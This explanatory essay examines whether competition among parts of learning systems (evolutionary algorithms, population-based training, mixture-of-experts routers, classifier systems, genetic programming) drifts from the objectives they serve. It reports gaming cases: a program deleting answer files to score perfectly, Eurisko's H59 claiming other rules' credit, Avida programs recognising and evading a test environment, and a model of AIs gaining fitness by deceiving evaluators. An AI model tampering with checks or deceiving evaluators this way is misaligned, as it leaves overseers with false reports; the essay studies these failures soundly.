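# Do Internal Selection Pressures Drift Away From the Goals That Fund Them? Evidence From Evolutionary Algorithms, Population-Based Training, Mixture-of-Experts Models and Ensembles

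## What are internal selection pressures, and what would count as drift?

Internal selection pressures are the forces inside a learning system that determine which of its parts multiply, keep training or gain influence, and which fade out. They arise wherever the parts of a system compete for scarce resources, such as places in the next generation, computing time, training data or votes. The people who fund the system want a result from it, such as accurate predictions on new cases, but its parts survive according to the rule that allocates these resources. Competition among the parts serves the funders when that rule closely tracks usefulness. Otherwise, the parts that prosper may do little for the whole system, or harm it.

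A *component* is any part of the system that competes with other parts for a scarce resource. "Competes" means only that what one component receives, another goes without, and it doesn't imply that components have motives. The *allocation rule* determines how much of the resource each component gets, which is that component's *share*. The *external objective* is the result people want when they give the whole system computing power and data.

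### Four systems with competing parts

An evolutionary algorithm searches for a good design by breeding candidate designs. Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, describe the usual loop: generate a random population of candidates, score each one with a fitness function, choose parents by their scores, recombine the parents' encodings, mutate the children, and repeat. The components are the candidates, which compete for offspring and may be strings of bits, computer programs or trading strategies. The external objective is whatever the experimenter wants designed. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, give the example of a legged robot, whose fitness function might measure how far it walks before it falls. They also describe digital worlds with no fitness function or set target,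 in which self-copying programs compete for memory or processor time.

Population-based training applies a similar idea to neural networks while they are still learning. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) train many networks in parallel, each with its own hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as the learning rate. Each run periodically compares its score with the others. A lagging run replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a better run, alters the hyperparameters slightly and continues training. The components are training runs, and they compete for further computing time. The external objective is the best model's final score on a measure the developer cares about, such as translation quality. This measure can differ from the one that each run's training steps improve.

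A mixture of experts is a kind of neural network layer, now common in large language models. In place of one block of computation it has many parallel ones, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines the layer's output as a weighted sum over the chosen experts. With *x* for the token's internal representation and *S(x)* for the few experts that the router scores highest, that is

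$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_{j \in S(x)} r_j(x)\, F_j(x).$$

Here *F<sub>j</sub>(x)* is what expert *j* computes from the token, and *r<sub>j</sub>(x)* is the weight the router gives to that expert. The open model Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each such layer and runs 8 of them per token. Experts compete for tokens, and an expert learns nothing from a token it does not run on. The external objective is to predict the next token well. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) already added random noise to the router's scores, partly to spread tokens more evenly across experts.

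An ensemble combines the predictions of several models by averaging or voting. The external objective is the accuracy of the combined prediction. Some ensembles give every member the same fixed weight, so members don't compete for it. Others raise the weight of members that have predicted well, which makes members compete. Suppose two members start with half the weight each, and an event happens to which one had given a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Bayes' rule changes their weights to 0.8 and 0.2. This update follows the same arithmetic as natural selection, although no member reproduces. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) extends this correspondence to many other learning methods.

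### Share and contribution

A component's *marginal contribution* is how much worse the whole system would do on the external objective without it. Internal drift can then be defined precisely as selection that raises some components' shares without improving the system's performance on that objective, or while making it worse. Drift is hard to detect because marginal contribution, unlike share, is hard to measure.

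Mixtures of experts show how hard the measurement can be. Engineers who want to shrink a model need to know which experts they can delete, so they have studied whether the most used experts are also the most useful, but papers disagree. *KEEP* (2026) treats it as established that how often an expert runs, or how much weight the router gives it, is by itself a poor guide to its contribution. *FN-Prune* (2026) reports that frequency predicts the damage from removal well enough that quality declines smoothly as engineers delete the least used experts, at least while they keep a moderate proportion.

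An experiment in *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile them. It switched off the most heavily weighted experts in a single layer of OLMoE, a small open model that runs eight experts per token, and measured the rise in prediction error. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight raised the average error by less than 0.083 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 and removing seven by 0.431. Where removing almost any expert does little harm, almost any method of choosing which to remove will look good, and this may partly explain why frequency has worked as a guide. The larger effect in the last layer may be specific to OLMoE, since a Qwen model in the same study did not show it.

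Redundancy also creates a problem for the definition. If two experts do the same job, deleting either one does not hurt performance, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, though deleting both could do serious damage. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) similarly criticizes the usual importance scores for rating each expert separately and ignoring how experts interact. *FN-Prune* describes one remedy, which is to estimate an expert's effect across many sampled subsets of the others. This takes a lot of computation, and its guarantee assumes that experts' contributions simply add up, which is not true when experts are redundant. A low marginal contribution is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not prove that a component contributes nothing to the system.

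### The Price equation as a criterion

Evolutionary biology has a precise way to ask whether selection favours a given trait. George Price published it in 1970, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from nothing more than the definition of an average. Let *z* be any measurable property of a component, here its contribution, and let *w* be its share, here its number of offspring. Then

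$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

The left side is the change in average contribution from one round to the next. The first term on the right is the covariance of share and contribution, divided by the average share. The covariance is positive when components with larger shares tend to contribute more, and negative when they tend to contribute less. The second term measures change during transmission. It is the average difference in contribution between descendants and their parents, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

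In a hypothetical population of two components, A contributes 10 and leaves 1 offspring, while B contributes 4 and leaves 3. The offspring are exact copies.

| | Contribution (*z*) | Offspring (*w*) | Portion of population before | Portion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

The average contribution starts at 7 and the average share is 2. The product of share and contribution is 10 for A and 12 for B, which averages 11. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 14, gives a covariance of −3. Dividing that by the average share gives −1.5, so the average contribution falls from 7 to 5.5. A direct count gives the same result, since one copy of A and three of B contribute 22 in total, an average of 5.5.

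If every offspring also learns something and so contributes 2 more than its parent did, the transmission term becomes +2, and the average rises from 7 to 7.5 even though selection still lowers it by 1.5. A system can therefore improve from round to round while its internal competition works against that improvement. This matters for neural networks, where ordinary training continues between rounds of selection and may hide selection's effect. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses the same split to separate the effect of selection in an evolutionary algorithm from that of recombination and mutation.

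Frank quotes two critics of the equation, the biologist Martin Nowak and the writer Roger Highfield, who call it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology". He accepts that it is an identity, true of any two populations with a mapping between them, and values it for cleanly separating selection from everything else. The equation describes one round and cannot predict the next without further assumptions, nor does it explain why B left more offspring than A. It also tracks the average component, whereas the external objective applies to the whole system. Population-based training returns only its single best model, so a fall in the average may do no harm, and an ensemble can gain from a weak member whose errors differ from the rest. A negative covariance is therefore a reason to check the external objective itself.

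One further extension bears on who pays for the system. Funding is also a form of selection, at a higher level: developers keep the systems that perform and abandon the others. It might seem that this would discipline the parts. Biologists have long studied the same tension in groups of organisms, and Powers, Penn and Watson (2012), in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups*, set out the classic model. Every member of a group gains a benefit *g* in proportion to the fraction of cooperators, *p*, and only cooperators pay a cost *a*:

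$$f_{\text{selfish}} = 1 + pg, \qquad f_{\text{cooperative}} = (1 + pg)(1 - a).$$

With *g* at 1 and *a* at 0.1, a group made up wholly of cooperators multiplies by 1.8 per round and a wholly selfish one by 1. But in a group that is half and half, selfish members multiply by 1.5 and cooperators by only 1.35. Selection between groups therefore favours cooperation, while selection within every mixed group favours selfishness. Which one prevails depends on how much the groups differ and on whether they disperse and re-form before selfish members take over within them. Similarly, choosing the best learning system from outside does not guarantee that selection inside it favours the same traits.

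### When the objective itself is wrong

Many well-known stories of artificial evolution going astray are not examples of internal drift. In 1994 the computer artist Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could move over land, and scored each one by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues recount that the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, turning their height into speed. Sims fixed this by letting each creature topple and settle before he measured its speed. In another case, researchers used GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolution, on a broken sorting routine. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a routine that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers to be out of order.

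In both cases internal selection worked as specified. The creatures that left the most offspring were the fastest by the stated measure, and the empty list passed the tests. The fault was a *misspecified objective*, an external objective that someone wrote down incorrectly, so that even perfect internal selection would favor the wrong things. In the Price equation, the covariance with share is positive if *z* is the score as written, but may well be negative if *z* is what Sims had in mind. To distinguish internal drift from misspecification, we have to test whether the allocation rule has diverged from the objective as written.

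A third anecdote from the same collection is a borderline case. The fitness function compared each program's output with a correct answer stored in a text file, and many programs that were plainly broken began to get perfect scores. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran, and with nothing to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all the others. The written objective was to match the answers, and no program met it, so the problem was more than a badly worded objective. Yet the deletion gave the program no advantage over the others, because when every score is equal, the covariance between share and anything else drops to zero and selection stalls.

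### Credit capture, concentration and short-horizon selection

If only the deleting program had received full marks, this would have been a clear case of *credit capture*, in which a component gains share by influencing how credit is assigned rather than by contributing. The standard historical example is a rule in Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s, that rose by attaching its name to other rules' successes.

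*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models what such an opening does over many generations of AI programs that design their own successors, while people divide computing resources among them. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one earned by real capability and one by deceiving the people who evaluate it. Harris proves that, under certain conditions, the population's averages for both parts rise to the highest reachable values. Two of the conditions are that fitness has an upper bound and that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a faithful copy that only ever copies itself. Contribution and credit capture can therefore rise together, so improving performance does not rule out capture. The theorem applies to a simplified world in which capability and deception evolve independently and gaining one does not reduce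 the other. If the two competed for effort, the external objective would presumably suffer as well.

*Concentration* means that a few components take most of the resource because an early lead brings them a larger share. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, scores better and so receives still more. In the extreme case, this ends in routing collapse, with most experts idle. Concentration can happen without any component taking undue credit. By the time an expert dominates, it may well be the best one available, and the loss is what the neglected experts could have become. Designers train mixture-of-experts models with a penalty that pushes towards equal use, but *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* notes that use stays highly uneven. Unequal use is not a fault in itself, since some of it may just reflect experts whose speciality seldom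 comes up.

*Short-horizon selection* acts on results so early that it removes components that would have done better later. Jaderberg and colleagues call their own method, population-based training, "inherently greedy". *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) illustrates the problem with the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Good hand-made schedules keep the learning rate high for much of training and then lower it. Greedy selection can lower it too soon, and the final network then performs worse than one trained on a good schedule. This happens even though the measure of success is right and no network has gamed its score, because selection acts on the scores too early.

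None of these failures requires a component to have intentions. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) applies Price's equation to chemical systems, citing his view that selection applies to collections of inanimate objects as much as to organisms. Filtering alone can produce behaviour that looks cunning. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Ofria then varied the inputs, but programs spread that performed the tasks that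 sped up replication only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates down each line of descent and deleting any program that replicated faster than its ancestors. The programs did not need to represent the test to evade it, because mutation supplied variants and the filter spared those that happened to look slow.

### Four checks

Calling something internal drift is a causal claim, and it needs more than a suspicious-looking winner. Four questions together make the case.

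1. **Is there selection on share?** Shares must differ between components, the differences must follow from something about the components, and that something must persist into the next round. Fixed equal weights fail this check at once, and so does pure luck.
2. **Can a component gain share without contributing?** Evidence comes from comparing shares with the results of removing components, with due allowance for redundancy, or from finding the route by which an idle component got paid.
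3. **Does the external objective suffer against a fair baseline?** A system can be imperfect and still beat every real alternative. The comparison has to hold computing power and data equal.
4. **Does changing the rule restore it?** If a different allocation rule brings performance back with the same components and the same written objective, the rule was at fault. Sims's repair does not qualify, because it changed the objective.

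*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a model of how to run the last two. The researchers took correct solutions to hard mathematics problems written by Qwen3-30B-A3B. At each token, they replaced the router's set of eight experts in the final layer with 32 other sets of eight, which kept the amount of computation the same, and recorded the probability each set gave to the token that came next. On the 79% of tokens where the alternatives were on average more than 90% confident, the choice of experts made little difference. On the hardest 7%, the router's own choice gave the next token a probability of 40.2%, and the best of the sets gave it 60.6%.

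That gap overstates how good the alternatives are, because it uses the best of 33 sets, picked after seeing the answer. The rankings are a fairer comparison. A random choice would rank first about 3% of the time and in the top ten about 30% of the time. On the hard tokens, the router's choice ranked first 0.8% of the time and in the top ten 36.7% of the time. So the router did little better than chance on the tokens where its choice mattered most.

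Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the final layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, and left every expert unchanged. This was enough to change results on competition mathematics, which they take as a sign that part of the problem is how tokens are allocated, not what the experts can do. The study provides no evidence on the second check, since it doesn't show any expert gaining tokens except through the router's lack of information. Training scores only the set of experts that ran, so the router gets no feedback on how another set would have done.

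## When have components taken credit they did not earn?

The clearest recorded case of credit capture comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 to discover new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb. It worked in fields including set theory, circuit design and war games. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored both concepts and heuristics as records with named fields, so heuristics could examine, rewrite and create other heuristics.

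Eurisko stored a score from 0 to 1000, called Worth, that reflected how useful an item had been to the program, for instance how little computing time it had wasted and how many interesting analogies it had led to. When several heuristics were relevant to a task, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal, so a high score gave a heuristic more chances to run.

### How H59 reached 999

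Eurisko could get rid of ordinary bad rules. It once generalized the heuristic H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version flagged itself as potentially relevant much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko detected this, deleted the new version, and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the change.

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, and its Worth quickly climbed to 999. Lenat could not see at first what made it so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a new conjecture appeared with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat, describes what is evidently the same rule and adds that it performed no useful function.

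Lenat found it "particularly difficult" to prevent tricks like rules putting their names on each other's work, because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code. Any check would have been part of that code, so a rule could in principle rewrite it, and a rule that happened to do so would score well and survive. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

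Lenat also read through the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time during the war-game runs, weeding out heuristics that looked invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. H59 drew attention because its score was so extreme. A rule that took less of other rules' credit might have escaped notice.

Eurisko's most famous success exploited loopholes that served Lenat's aim, whereas H59 served no objective at all. The program designed the fleets that won the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of Traveller, a space war game, largely by finding loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100 and did no harm. Such loopholes would have been useless for designing real warships, but Lenat's aim was to win the tournament.

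The story documents the mechanism of internal drift well but gives little evidence of the damage. Lenat identified exactly how an idle rule got credit, but he did not report how many discoveries the program lost while H59 was running, or compare otherwise identical runs with and without the protected layer. This is a single anecdote, and Johnson's version is not independent of Lenat's. Outsiders could not check it for decades because the source files stayed password-protected until Lenat's death, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*. seveno4's *EURISKO* reports that the recovered program now runs again, so someone could attempt the comparison.

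### The bucket brigade

Protecting the accounts stops a rule from forging entries, but the wrong rules can still receive credit without any tampering. This can happen in learning classifier systems, which the computer scientist John Holland introduced in 1976.

A learning classifier system is a population of if-then rules that learns by trial and error. One process scores the existing rules, and a genetic algorithm breeds new rules from those with the best scores. *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) describes each rule's condition as a string of the symbols 0, 1 and #, where # matches anything, so the condition 1#1 applies to both 111 and 101. A rule is more general the more # symbols its condition contains, and its specificity is the fraction of symbols that are not #.

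In the version that Holland set out in 1980, each rule has a single score, called strength. When several rules match the current situation, they compete through bids:

$$\text{bid} = \beta \times \text{specificity} \times \text{strength},$$

where *β* is a constant well below 1. The larger a rule's bid, the better its chance of acting. A rule that wins pays its bid, and the payment goes to the rules that won on the previous step. The rule behind the last action before a reward collects the reward itself. Holland called this scheme the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

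Suppose one rule opens a door and a second takes the food behind it, for a reward of 100. Both start with a strength of 100 and bid a tenth of their strength on each run. On the first run, the second rule gives its bid of 10 to the first rule and collects the reward, which leaves it with 190. The first rule also gives up a bid of 10, so it stays at 100. On the next run, the second rule bids 19, and the first rule gains 9. If the runs continue, the second rule's bids keep passing credit back to the first, which never takes the food itself. Both strengths rise towards 1000, at which point each rule gives up 100 and receives 100 per run.

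This payment chain, which later internal markets such as the Hayek machine developed further, prevents H59's trick. A rule gets nothing unless it wins the right to act and pays for that right. The genetic algorithm also uses strength as its fitness score, so strength determines both which rules act now and which kinds of rule exist later.

In Holland's earlier system, CS-1, which he built with Judith Reitman in 1978, each rule predicted its reward, and the system sharply reduced the score of any rule that predicted too much. The bucket brigade dropped this penalty and gave rules credit for what they made possible on average. Bull thinks this was perhaps the most significant change between the two systems, because it weakened the pressure on rules to behave consistently.

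### Credit earned in one state and spent in another

A rule that is excellent in one situation and useless in another can still have a high average payoff. Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, that occur equally often. A general rule recommends the same action in both states and earns 1000 in A and 0 in B. Another rule applies only in B, where it recommends the correct action and earns 100. Each rule's strength is its average payoff.

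| | Payoff in A | Payoff in B | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | 1000 | 0 | 500 |
| Correct rule for B | does not apply | 100 | 100 |

When B occurs, the general rule outbids the correct one by 500 to 100, and the system earns 0 instead of 100. Its average income over both states is therefore 500 per step instead of 550. The general rule also produces more offspring, so the error spreads.

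Holland's bonus for specific rules does not fix this in the long run. Under the bucket brigade, a rule's strength stops changing when its average bid equals its average income, so a general rule keeps gaining strength until its bid reaches about 500, despite its low specificity.

The computer scientist Tim Kovacs calls such rules *strong overgenerals*: they apply too widely, yet they are stronger than the correct rules in the states where they are wrong. In *Rule Fitness and Pathology in Learning Classifier Systems*, Kovacs (2004) describes them as the "Achilles' heel" of systems that select rules by strength. Kovacs, Worthy and Spears, in *Towards a Theory of Strong Overgeneral Classifiers*, show that they depend on the reward function. If the correct action in B also paid 1000, the general rule's strength of 500 would lose to it. More generally, let *p* be the fraction of occasions on which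 the state is A, *a* the general rule's payoff there, and *b* the correct rule's payoff in B. If the general rule earns nothing in B, it wins there whenever

$$p\,a > b.$$

With payoffs of 1000 and 100, A needs to make up only a little more than a tenth of the cases.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by rewarding all correct actions equally, but this is difficult in tasks with many steps because actions close to the reward are naturally worth more than earlier ones. One common setting discounts a reward by 29% for each step back. If the last action on a path receives 1000, the correct actions before it receive 710, 504 and 358. Suppose a faulty rule applies equally often at the last step, where it is right, and three steps earlier, where it is wrong and receives nothing. It averages 500, more than the 358 that a correct rule receives at the earlier step. In a maze, a wrong turn usually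 only delays reaching the food, so the faulty rule would average more than 500. Kovacs notes that all but trivial multi-step tasks have strongly uneven values.

A strong overgeneral rule is a case of internal drift, but not of credit capture in H59's sense, because it does useful work in A and doesn't alter the accounts. The system pools the rule's earnings from different states into one number, so credit earned in A helps the rule win control in B. If another rule can handle A, deleting the overgeneral rule would raise the system's income, even though that rule has the largest share in the population.

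### Paying rules for accuracy

In 1995, Stewart Wilson introduced XCS, a classifier system that bases each rule's fitness on how accurately the rule predicts the payoff that will follow its action. Predicted payoffs still guide the choice of action, but a high payoff no longer gives a rule more offspring.

In the example, the general rule's best single prediction is 500, which is wrong by 500 every time because the actual payoff is always 1000 or 0. The correct rule for B predicts 100 and receives 100, so its fitness is high and the general rule's is low, even though the correct rule earns only a fifth as much on average. The general rule's large payoff in A can no longer make up for its mistake in B, because the gap between the two payoffs makes the rule inaccurate. A rule that always earned 0 would also count as accurate, and it would be worth keeping because it identifies an action to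 avoid.

Kovacs tested this explanation by comparing XCS with SB-XCS, a system that selects rules by strength. In a deliberately simplified analysis, strong overgenerals were fit in SB-XCS and unfit in XCS. In an earlier chapter, *Strength or Accuracy?*, Kovacs had concluded that accuracy appeared to have several significant advantages as a measure of fitness. Consistent with this, strength-based systems had long adapted and generalized poorly on some fairly simple tasks, where XCS seemed to do both well.

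Researchers often tested classifier systems on small true-or-false functions. Kovacs and Kerber show in *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search* that a system can classify such functions very accurately using only the random rules it started with. A high score on such an easy test may therefore be little evidence of whether the genetic algorithm favoured the right rules.

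### The defence of strength

Much of the criticism of strength-based fitness was based on one system, ZCS, which Wilson published in 1994 as a simplified version of Holland's design. ZCS performed well in simulated mazes, but not optimally. Cliff and Ross (1995), in *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, rebuilt the system and reproduced Wilson's results, but found that it failed on longer tasks. They suggested overgeneral rules as the cause.

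In *ZCS Redux* (2002), Bull and Hurst argued that the critics had overlooked fitness sharing in ZCS. When several rules recommend the chosen action, they split the reward equally, so each rule receives less as more rules recommend that action. Holland included a similar division of external reward in a 1985 description of the bucket brigade but left it out of the better-known 1986 version.

Sharing changes the outcome of the example above. Suppose a population of 400 rules contains only specialists, and each rule's fitness is the payoff divided by the number of rules that share it. The population settles when every rule earns the same amount. This happens with about 364 rules for A and 36 for B, each earning about 2.75, so the larger payoff in A supports more rules instead of making each one stronger. A single general rule added to this population earns about 2.75 in A and nothing in B. Its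 average is about 1.4, half what the specialists earn, so it tends to die out.

Bull and Hurst built a mathematical model of a similar task, with two possible inputs and two actions. One action earned 3000 on the first input but only 8 on the second, where the other action earned 1000. A rule that always took the first action would average 1504 and beat the correct rule for the second input. Without sharing, the population converged on the specialist that earned 3000, leaving no rule for the second input. With sharing, it kept four kinds of rule, and the correct actions prevailed on both inputs. The two versions differed only in how they divided credit, so the method of dividing credit caused the failure.

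Sharing no longer protected the correct rules when the researchers raised the wrong action's payoff on the second input from 8 to 800. The overgeneral rule then took a larger part of the population than any correct rule for that input. The researchers next made the model more realistic by letting each rule's fitness adjust gradually to its payoffs. At a learning rate of 0.2, the population converged on the two correct specialists, and it still did so, though more slowly, when 398 of the 400 initial rules were general. Raising only the learning rate, to 0.8, gave the most recent payoff much more weight, and the overgeneral rule won again.

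With suitable settings, ZCS itself then performed optimally in three standard mazes, including some where its earlier results had been much of the evidence against it. Bull has since said this work shows that the criticism of Holland's approach was incorrect. That is too strong, given how the model behaved at the higher learning rate, and Bull himself describes ZCS as particularly sensitive to some of its parameters in his history of the field. The results do show that selecting rules by payoff need not lead to drift.

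Basing fitness on accuracy can also misassign credit. Kovacs designed tasks in which payoffs varied much more in some states than in others, and found that XCS could favour overgeneral rules in these tasks, while SB-XCS did not. Pier Luca Lanzi points out that XCS judges a rule's accuracy relative to the other rules that apply in the same situation, so an inaccurate rule with no rivals there can still have high fitness and reproduce. Random noise in the rewards is also a problem, because even a rule that always takes the best action cannot predict its payoff exactly. This may help explain a 2005 result that Bull reports, in which ZCS outperformed XCS in some classes of noisy task.

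## Do evolving populations favour survival over solving the task?

An evolving population can drift away from its task even when every candidate is scored correctly. In an evolutionary algorithm, a candidate's score determines how often it becomes a parent, but the number of descendants it leaves also depends on how many of its children still work after recombination and mutation alter them. If two candidates have the same score, selection favours the one whose children are more likely to work, whether or not that helps with the task.

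### Code that does nothing

Genetic programming is the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves programs, usually represented as trees with operations such as AND at the branching points and inputs at the tips. The main way of making a child is crossover, which replaces a random subtree of one parent with a subtree from another. Researchers noticed early on that the trees kept growing without a matching gain in performance, and named this growth bloat. Much of the extra code has no effect on the output. For example, "0 AND x" is always 0, so x can be a subtree of any size. Researchers call this inactive code introns, after the non-coding parts of genes.

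Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, let this process run far longer than usual. Each population had 500 programs, and the task was a small logic function with six inputs. In the first run, every program had a perfect score by generation 312, but the program trees kept growing. The run ended at generation 5,355, when crossover first hit the limit of a million nodes. On average, only about 500 nodes of a program affected its output.

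One explanation is that inactive code protects a program's children. Suppose two program trees do the same job with the same 50 working nodes, but one has 100 nodes in total and the other has 1,000. If crossover picks a node at random, it hits working code half the time in the small program and 5% of the time in the large one. If half of those hits ruin the child, 75% of the small program's children still work, compared with 97.5% of the large program's. The large program therefore leaves 1.3 times as many working children. If that advantage lasted ten generations, its line would grow about 14-fold relative to the other, even though both had the same score.

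Langdon's figures show how strong the protection can be. Over 500 generations after the whole population reached a perfect score, 99.6% of crossovers changed only code that could not affect the output, because it sat beneath a subtree whose value was constant. Only about 0.4% of the children of these crossovers were faulty, usually because the change had disturbed the constant. The other crossovers, about two per generation, produced an average of 0.8 faulty children per generation, a failure rate of around 40%.

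### Rival explanations of bloat

Protection is one of at least four explanations for bloat, and another is *removal bias*. Inactive code tends to lie far from the root of the tree, in fairly small subtrees. Crossover can therefore remove only a little code without damaging the program, but the piece it inserts can be any size. As a result, the children that still work are, on average, larger than their parents.

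A third explanation is that there are more long programs than short ones. Once a population stops finding improvements, selection mostly preserves different programs that behave the same as the best one so far. Every behaviour has a shortest program but no longest one, so most of these programs are long.

The fourth is *crossover bias*. Crossover alone does not change average program size, but repeated crossover produces many very small programs. These are usually too small to do the task, so selection removes them and the average size rises.

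All four depend on selection, and experiments show that selection is necessary for bloat. *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf and Bakurov, 2024) recounts Walter Tackett's 1994 finding that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection and did not bloat when selection ignored fitness. When Langdon switched selection off, average program size rose and fell, apparently at random.

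Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, tested what happens without crossover. Their system stored probabilities for each way of building a formula and used them to write every new population from scratch. It then shifted the probabilities towards the two best formulas and away from the two worst. They compared it with ordinary genetic programming on a problem from mechanics, with 20 runs of two million evaluations each. Formulas stayed almost constant in size in the new system, but in ordinary genetic programming they shrank at first and then grew exponentially. This counts against the idea that long programs win just because there are more of them, since that effect should appear without crossover too. However, the new system also capped the depth of its formulas, which may itself have limited their size. The test also can't separate the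 other three explanations, which all depend on crossover.

Langdon's data help separate them. He examined 6,695 faulty children whose parents both had perfect scores. About 51% were smaller than the parent that supplied their root, and 30% were larger, which fits removal bias. Parent size had a much larger effect, with 90% of those parents smaller than average. Crossover bias depends on selection removing programs too small to do the task, but these parents did it perfectly. Their children were at greater risk because the parents had less inactive code to absorb the damage. In this run, at least, protection looks like the main cause of late growth.

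Crossover bias still partly explains program sizes, since a theory of random crossover predicted the general shape of their distribution quite well. No explanation fully accounts for the long periods in which programs shrank, which were too marked to be chance.

The selection behind this growth was weak. Choosing parents for the next generation took 1,000 contests, each among seven randomly drawn programs. A single faulty program's low score could affect only about 14 of those contests, but this was enough to keep the trees growing over thousands of generations. Selection for growth also weakens as trees get larger, because larger trees have fewer faulty children to remove. Langdon found some evidence of a rough limit to bloat in runs of up to 100,000 generations, but by then some programs had more than 100 million nodes.

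### Does inactive code help?

A bloated program earns its score by giving correct answers, not by exploiting flaws in the evaluator. Its inactive code gives it an advantage under the rule that allocates offspring, because more of its descendants survive selection.

It is less clear how much this harms the external objective. Bloat uses up memory and computing time, and can end a run early. Banzhaf and Bakurov add that code which makes a program harder to damage also makes it harder to improve. But in Ratle and Sebag's comparison, the best program from ordinary genetic programming ended up very small even though most of the population was huge. The experimenter keeps only the best program, so in that case bloat mainly wasted computation.

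Inactive code may even help the search. Ratle and Sebag cite earlier work in which deleting it in every generation made genetic programming perform significantly worse. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf (2025), in *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming*, note that many researchers believe inactive code supplies raw material for new variants. The paper also describes a prominent theory that bloat arises because ordinary tree-based programs have no built-in way to preserve useful parts.

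If that theory is right, gentler crossover should be a better remedy than deleting code. Kocherovsky and Banzhaf tested gentler operators in a type of genetic programming that stores programs as fixed-length lists of instructions. On ten formula-finding problems, with 50 runs per method on each, crossover and mutation gave better results when they kept instructions whole. This supports protecting code from disruption, but because the programs had a fixed length, it does not show that gentler operators prevent bloat.

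### Mutation rates that evolve

A lower mutation rate protects offspring more directly than inactive code does. If programs can pass on their mutation rates, selection may therefore lower them, even when the population needs mutations to improve.

*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) tested this in Avida, a digital world of self-copying programs that are rewarded for performing certain functions. The researchers first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per program per generation, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each rate. Final fitness was highest at a rate of 4.641.

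They then made the mutation rate heritable and let it evolve, starting either above or below this optimum.

| Mutation rate | Mean final fitness (log scale) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.641 | 14.45 |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 4.61 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 1.23 |

The scale is logarithmic, so these differences are orders of magnitude. Mutation rates that started at 10 fell past the optimum and kept falling. Those that started at 0.001 rose for a while but stayed at less than a hundredth of the optimum. Rates also evolved to be too low when the researchers changed the ancestral program, the number of rewarded functions, how often the environment changed and how mutation rates themselves mutated.

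High mutation rates harm a population immediately and benefit it only later. At an average of 4.641 random mutations per program, only about 1% of offspring would be exact copies of their parents, and many of the mutations that have an effect are harmful. In the fixed-rate runs, the lowest rate produced the fittest populations during the first 50 generations, and the 4.641 rate did so only after about generation 230. In another test, otherwise identical programs competed against each other, half with the best long-term mutation rate and half with no mutation at all. The programs that never mutated drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations in all 50 trials, even though they could never improve without mutation.

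Clune and colleagues suspected the outcome depended on the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible program. On a smooth landscape, a population can improve through small steps that each raise fitness, but on a rugged one it has to pass through less fit programs to reach fitter ones. To compare the two, the researchers built a simple version of Avida in which fitness depended only on how many copies of one instruction a program contained. They alternated between two seasons that favoured different numbers of copies, so populations always had something to adapt to.

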